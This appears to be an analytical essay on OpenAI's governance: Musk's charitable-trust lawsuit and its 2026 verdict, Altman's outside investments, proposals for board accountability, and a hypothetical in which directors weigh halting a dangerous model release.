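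A charitable trust requires an intention to create one, some property and a charitable purpose. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers indicated she would be inclined to block the restructuring OpenAI was then planning if Musk's donations had created a trust. OpenAI argued that Musk had made ordinary gifts for its general purposes. It also argued that he had given up any claim by donating largely through *donor-advised funds*, which legally own the money while the donor recommends where it should go.

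Gonzalez Rogers rejected the second argument in January 2026 and ruled that a donor could sue to enforce the terms of his gift. California courts once left such cases to the attorney general, but the state's supreme court decided in 1964 that others with a special interest in a charity could bring them too. In a later case, a donor who had funded a surgery professorship was able to sue the university's foundation for not meeting the gift's conditions. Whether Musk had attached any conditions was a question for the trial.

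The evidence made both OpenAI and Musk look bad. In 2019 OpenAI moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. The nonprofit would share in the profits only after investors had received more than $250 billion. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had written privately in 2017 that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. But Musk himself had proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow".

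Musk dropped his fraud claims on the eve of the trial, according to *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026). That left claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had assisted the breach. *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Musk wanted $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal as an officer and director. Musk, a donor, was therefore asking a court to remove Altman, which OpenAI's own board had failed to do in 2023.

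On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, 2026). The cut-off for the first of his claims was August 2021, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Musk said that OpenAI had changed so gradually that he could not have discovered the breach until 2023. But Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit business in 2018, and in 2020 Musk complained publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

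Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that the jurors were instructed to stop once they found that the claims had been filed too late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it two days later. Both sides claimed more than the jury had decided. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the Daily Journal that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts", while Musk wrote that the only question was *when* Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity.

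Musk promised to appeal, but he would normally need a separate final judgment first, because other claims in the case, mainly about competition, are unresolved. He requested one on 19 May. Mondaq's review, which covers events up to August, found that the judge had not entered it and that Musk had not filed an appeal. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026), from 26 November, still mentions only his promise. An appeal court would examine the judge's decision, since an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" there, as law professor Shari Diamond told Bloomberg Law in *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026).

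The case leaves donors with a right to sue that is easy to lose. A charity can drift from its mission in many small steps, each too minor to seem worth a lawsuit, and by the time the drift is obvious, the deadline to sue over the most important step may have passed. Few donors can afford such a lawsuit. Musk could, but he also owned a competitor of OpenAI, which accused him of trying to sabotage it. Anthropic has investors instead of donors, so nobody could bring a case like his against its directors.

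### Directors' outside investments

Directors with a personal interest in a decision lose much of the deference that courts normally give them. Altman owned no OpenAI shares directly, but at the end of 2025 he held stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that had done business with it. Musk's lawyer showed the jury a list of nine such companies. The table gives the stakes with published values and adds Reddit, whose shares Altman had sold by then.

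| Company | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy (nuclear fusion) | About $1.65 billion, roughly a third of the company | Agreements in 2024 and March 2026 on future power |
| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | A deal whose value is not public |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | $258 million | A deal whose value is not public |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | A $10 billion computing deal |
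| Reddit (online forums) | Sold; worth over $600 million when the company listed in 2024 | A $200 million data deal in May 2024 |

The size of a stake is a poor guide to the size of the conflict of interest. The Cerebras deal is enormous, but if it doubled the value of Altman's stake, he would gain only $3.2 million, which is trivial compared with the $4 billion fortune Forbes estimates he has. Helion has no revenue and has not yet proved its technology commercially, so a promise from a customer like OpenAI could change what investors will pay for it. A 10% rise in Helion's value would be worth about $165 million to Altman.

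Delaware law allows deals in which a director has an interest. They are generally safe from challenge if he discloses the important facts and a majority of the directors without an interest approve them in good faith. The interested director usually recuses himself. After the events of 2023, OpenAI set up an audit committee to review potential conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*.

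Altman testified that he had recused himself from the 2024 Helion agreement "on both sides". When asked what this meant, he said his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported. He added that OpenAI had never bought any power from Helion. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, testified that Altman had been "proactive and transparent" about his investments.

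If both men are right, Altman probably followed the usual rules, but those rules leave a chief executive a lot of influence. He testified that he had asked the board to explore working with Helion in late 2022 and had vouched for the deal. He also spent "a huge percentage" of his time securing energy and computing for OpenAI while chairing Helion's board, which he did until March 2026. Directors who vote without him in the room still know what he wants, and the staff who prepare their papers work for him. He took part in the Reddit negotiations. He said that the deal came out of mediation after a legal threat, that the board had asked him to join because he knew most about it, and that the directors approved the final terms. A stricter rule would keep an executive with a personal interest in a deal out of it from the first suggestion and give the directors their own adviser on the price.

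Much less is public about the other directors. Shivon Zilis, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, also worked for Musk. Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation had invested in OpenAI's partnership while he was a director. Brockman's private notes from 2017, before OpenAI created its for-profit arm, include the question "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The note does not prove that he made any improper decisions, but a full register of directors' interests would let outsiders judge for themselves.

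Politicians took up Altman's investments in May 2026. The House Oversight Committee asked OpenAI to provide documents on conflicts of interest by 22 May and to have a senior executive brief it. Ten attorneys general, all Republicans, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales, to examine the issue before OpenAI listed its shares. The ten did not include the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who have the clearest authority over the Foundation. The SEC declined to comment, and neither it nor the committee appears to have announced any findings since. OpenAI has since postponed its listing, which makes the attorneys general's request less urgent.

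### Proposals for wider accountability

Letting public officials fill a few board seats would be a modest step towards Altman's 2023 idea of a board that represents all of humanity. Even two public directors on a board of eleven would see the same papers as the other directors and could tell an attorney general about a breach while there was still time to act.

The main objection to letting officials appoint directors is that officials have interests of their own. A government that wants powerful AI for its army might appoint directors who will hurry a release, and companies might lobby for friendly candidates. James Comer, who chairs the House committee investigating Altman's conflicts, had supported Musk's work for the government the year before. That does not make Comer's questions unfair, but it shows that officials can have allies in the industry. Directors appointed by US officials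 would also answer to a country with about 4% of the world's people.

Long, staggered terms would reduce this danger. If a board had nine public seats and one came up each year, a president in office for four years could fill four of them, one short of a majority. With three-year terms, the same president could fill them all. Different bodies could also share the appointments, so that no single party controlled them. These measures would make capture slower and more visible, but a government in power long enough could still achieve it. Public directors therefore seem safer as a minority who can raise an alarm than as a majority who run the company.

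Publishing directors' votes and reasons would be easier and would not give politicians any board seats. OpenAI's safety committee could publish how each member voted on a delay and why, perhaps six months later, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The public would then know whether the two delays its chair described were serious. Attorneys general and donors would also learn of a change of direction before their time to sue ran out. Directors may become more guarded if their reasons will be made public. A company will also be tempted to label embarrassing facts as secrets, so someone outside it should check what it leaves out.

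Fixed terms help only if someone outside the group has a say in the replacements. The one-year terms of Anthropic's trustees do little by themselves, since trustees who agree with one another can keep reappointing each other indefinitely. A limit of, say, six years in total would force some turnover, though departing trustees could still be replaced by their friends. Letting an outside body choose every third trustee would do more.

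An outside reviewer could also examine the trustees every two or three years. She could check whether they had asked for the information they were entitled to, declared their interests and filled vacancies promptly, without judging their opinions about AI. The question about vacancies is fair because the trustees left a board seat empty for more than four months. Someone would have to choose the reviewer, but if her full report were published, outsiders could judge her work without another layer of review. They could not judge WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal because OpenAI released only a summary.

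### A hard case

Suppose OpenAI has finished a model that helps doctors diagnose illness and is likely to earn $1 billion a month. The directors on its safety committee study the test results and conclude that the model could also help someone make a deadly virus. They believe the mission requires them to halt it. Most of the staff disagree, investors are furious, and the government wants the model released before a rival country has one like it.

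The law mostly supports the directors. The committee can halt the release, the directors must ignore lost profits on a safety question, and an attorney general would struggle to show that they had betrayed a charity by being careful. But the law would protect them equally if they had misread the tests.

Whether directors should delay a release depends on a probability that nobody knows. Suppose a model would save 500 lives a month, so 1,500 people would die if its release were delayed three months for extra safety work. If that work would prevent a disaster that would otherwise kill 100,000 people, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of the disaster is above 1.5% (1,500 ÷ 100,000). A director who puts the chance at 3% should halt the release, while one who may be just as sincere but puts it at 1% should allow it.

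The directors should therefore ask how much the others know. They can learn very little from investors' anger, because investors would profit from the release. Many employees own shares too, but the engineers who ran the tests may have noticed something the directors missed. The government deserves more attention, since voters can remove it and it may have secret intelligence about the rival. But it answers to one country, while OpenAI's mission covers everyone. If the legislature passes a valid law requiring the release, the directors should obey it or resign and explain why, but a call from the president does not have the same authority.

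A reasonable compromise would let the directors halt the model on their own judgement for 60 days, provided they publish their main reasons and show the dangerous details to evaluators with security clearance. To extend the halt, they would need support from evaluators whom neither they nor the executives had chosen. If those evaluators found no good evidence of the danger, the directors should lift the halt even if they remained convinced, because directors can be sincere and still be wrong. If the evaluators disagreed, a further short delay would be safer, since OpenAI could still release the model later but could not take back instructions for making a virus.
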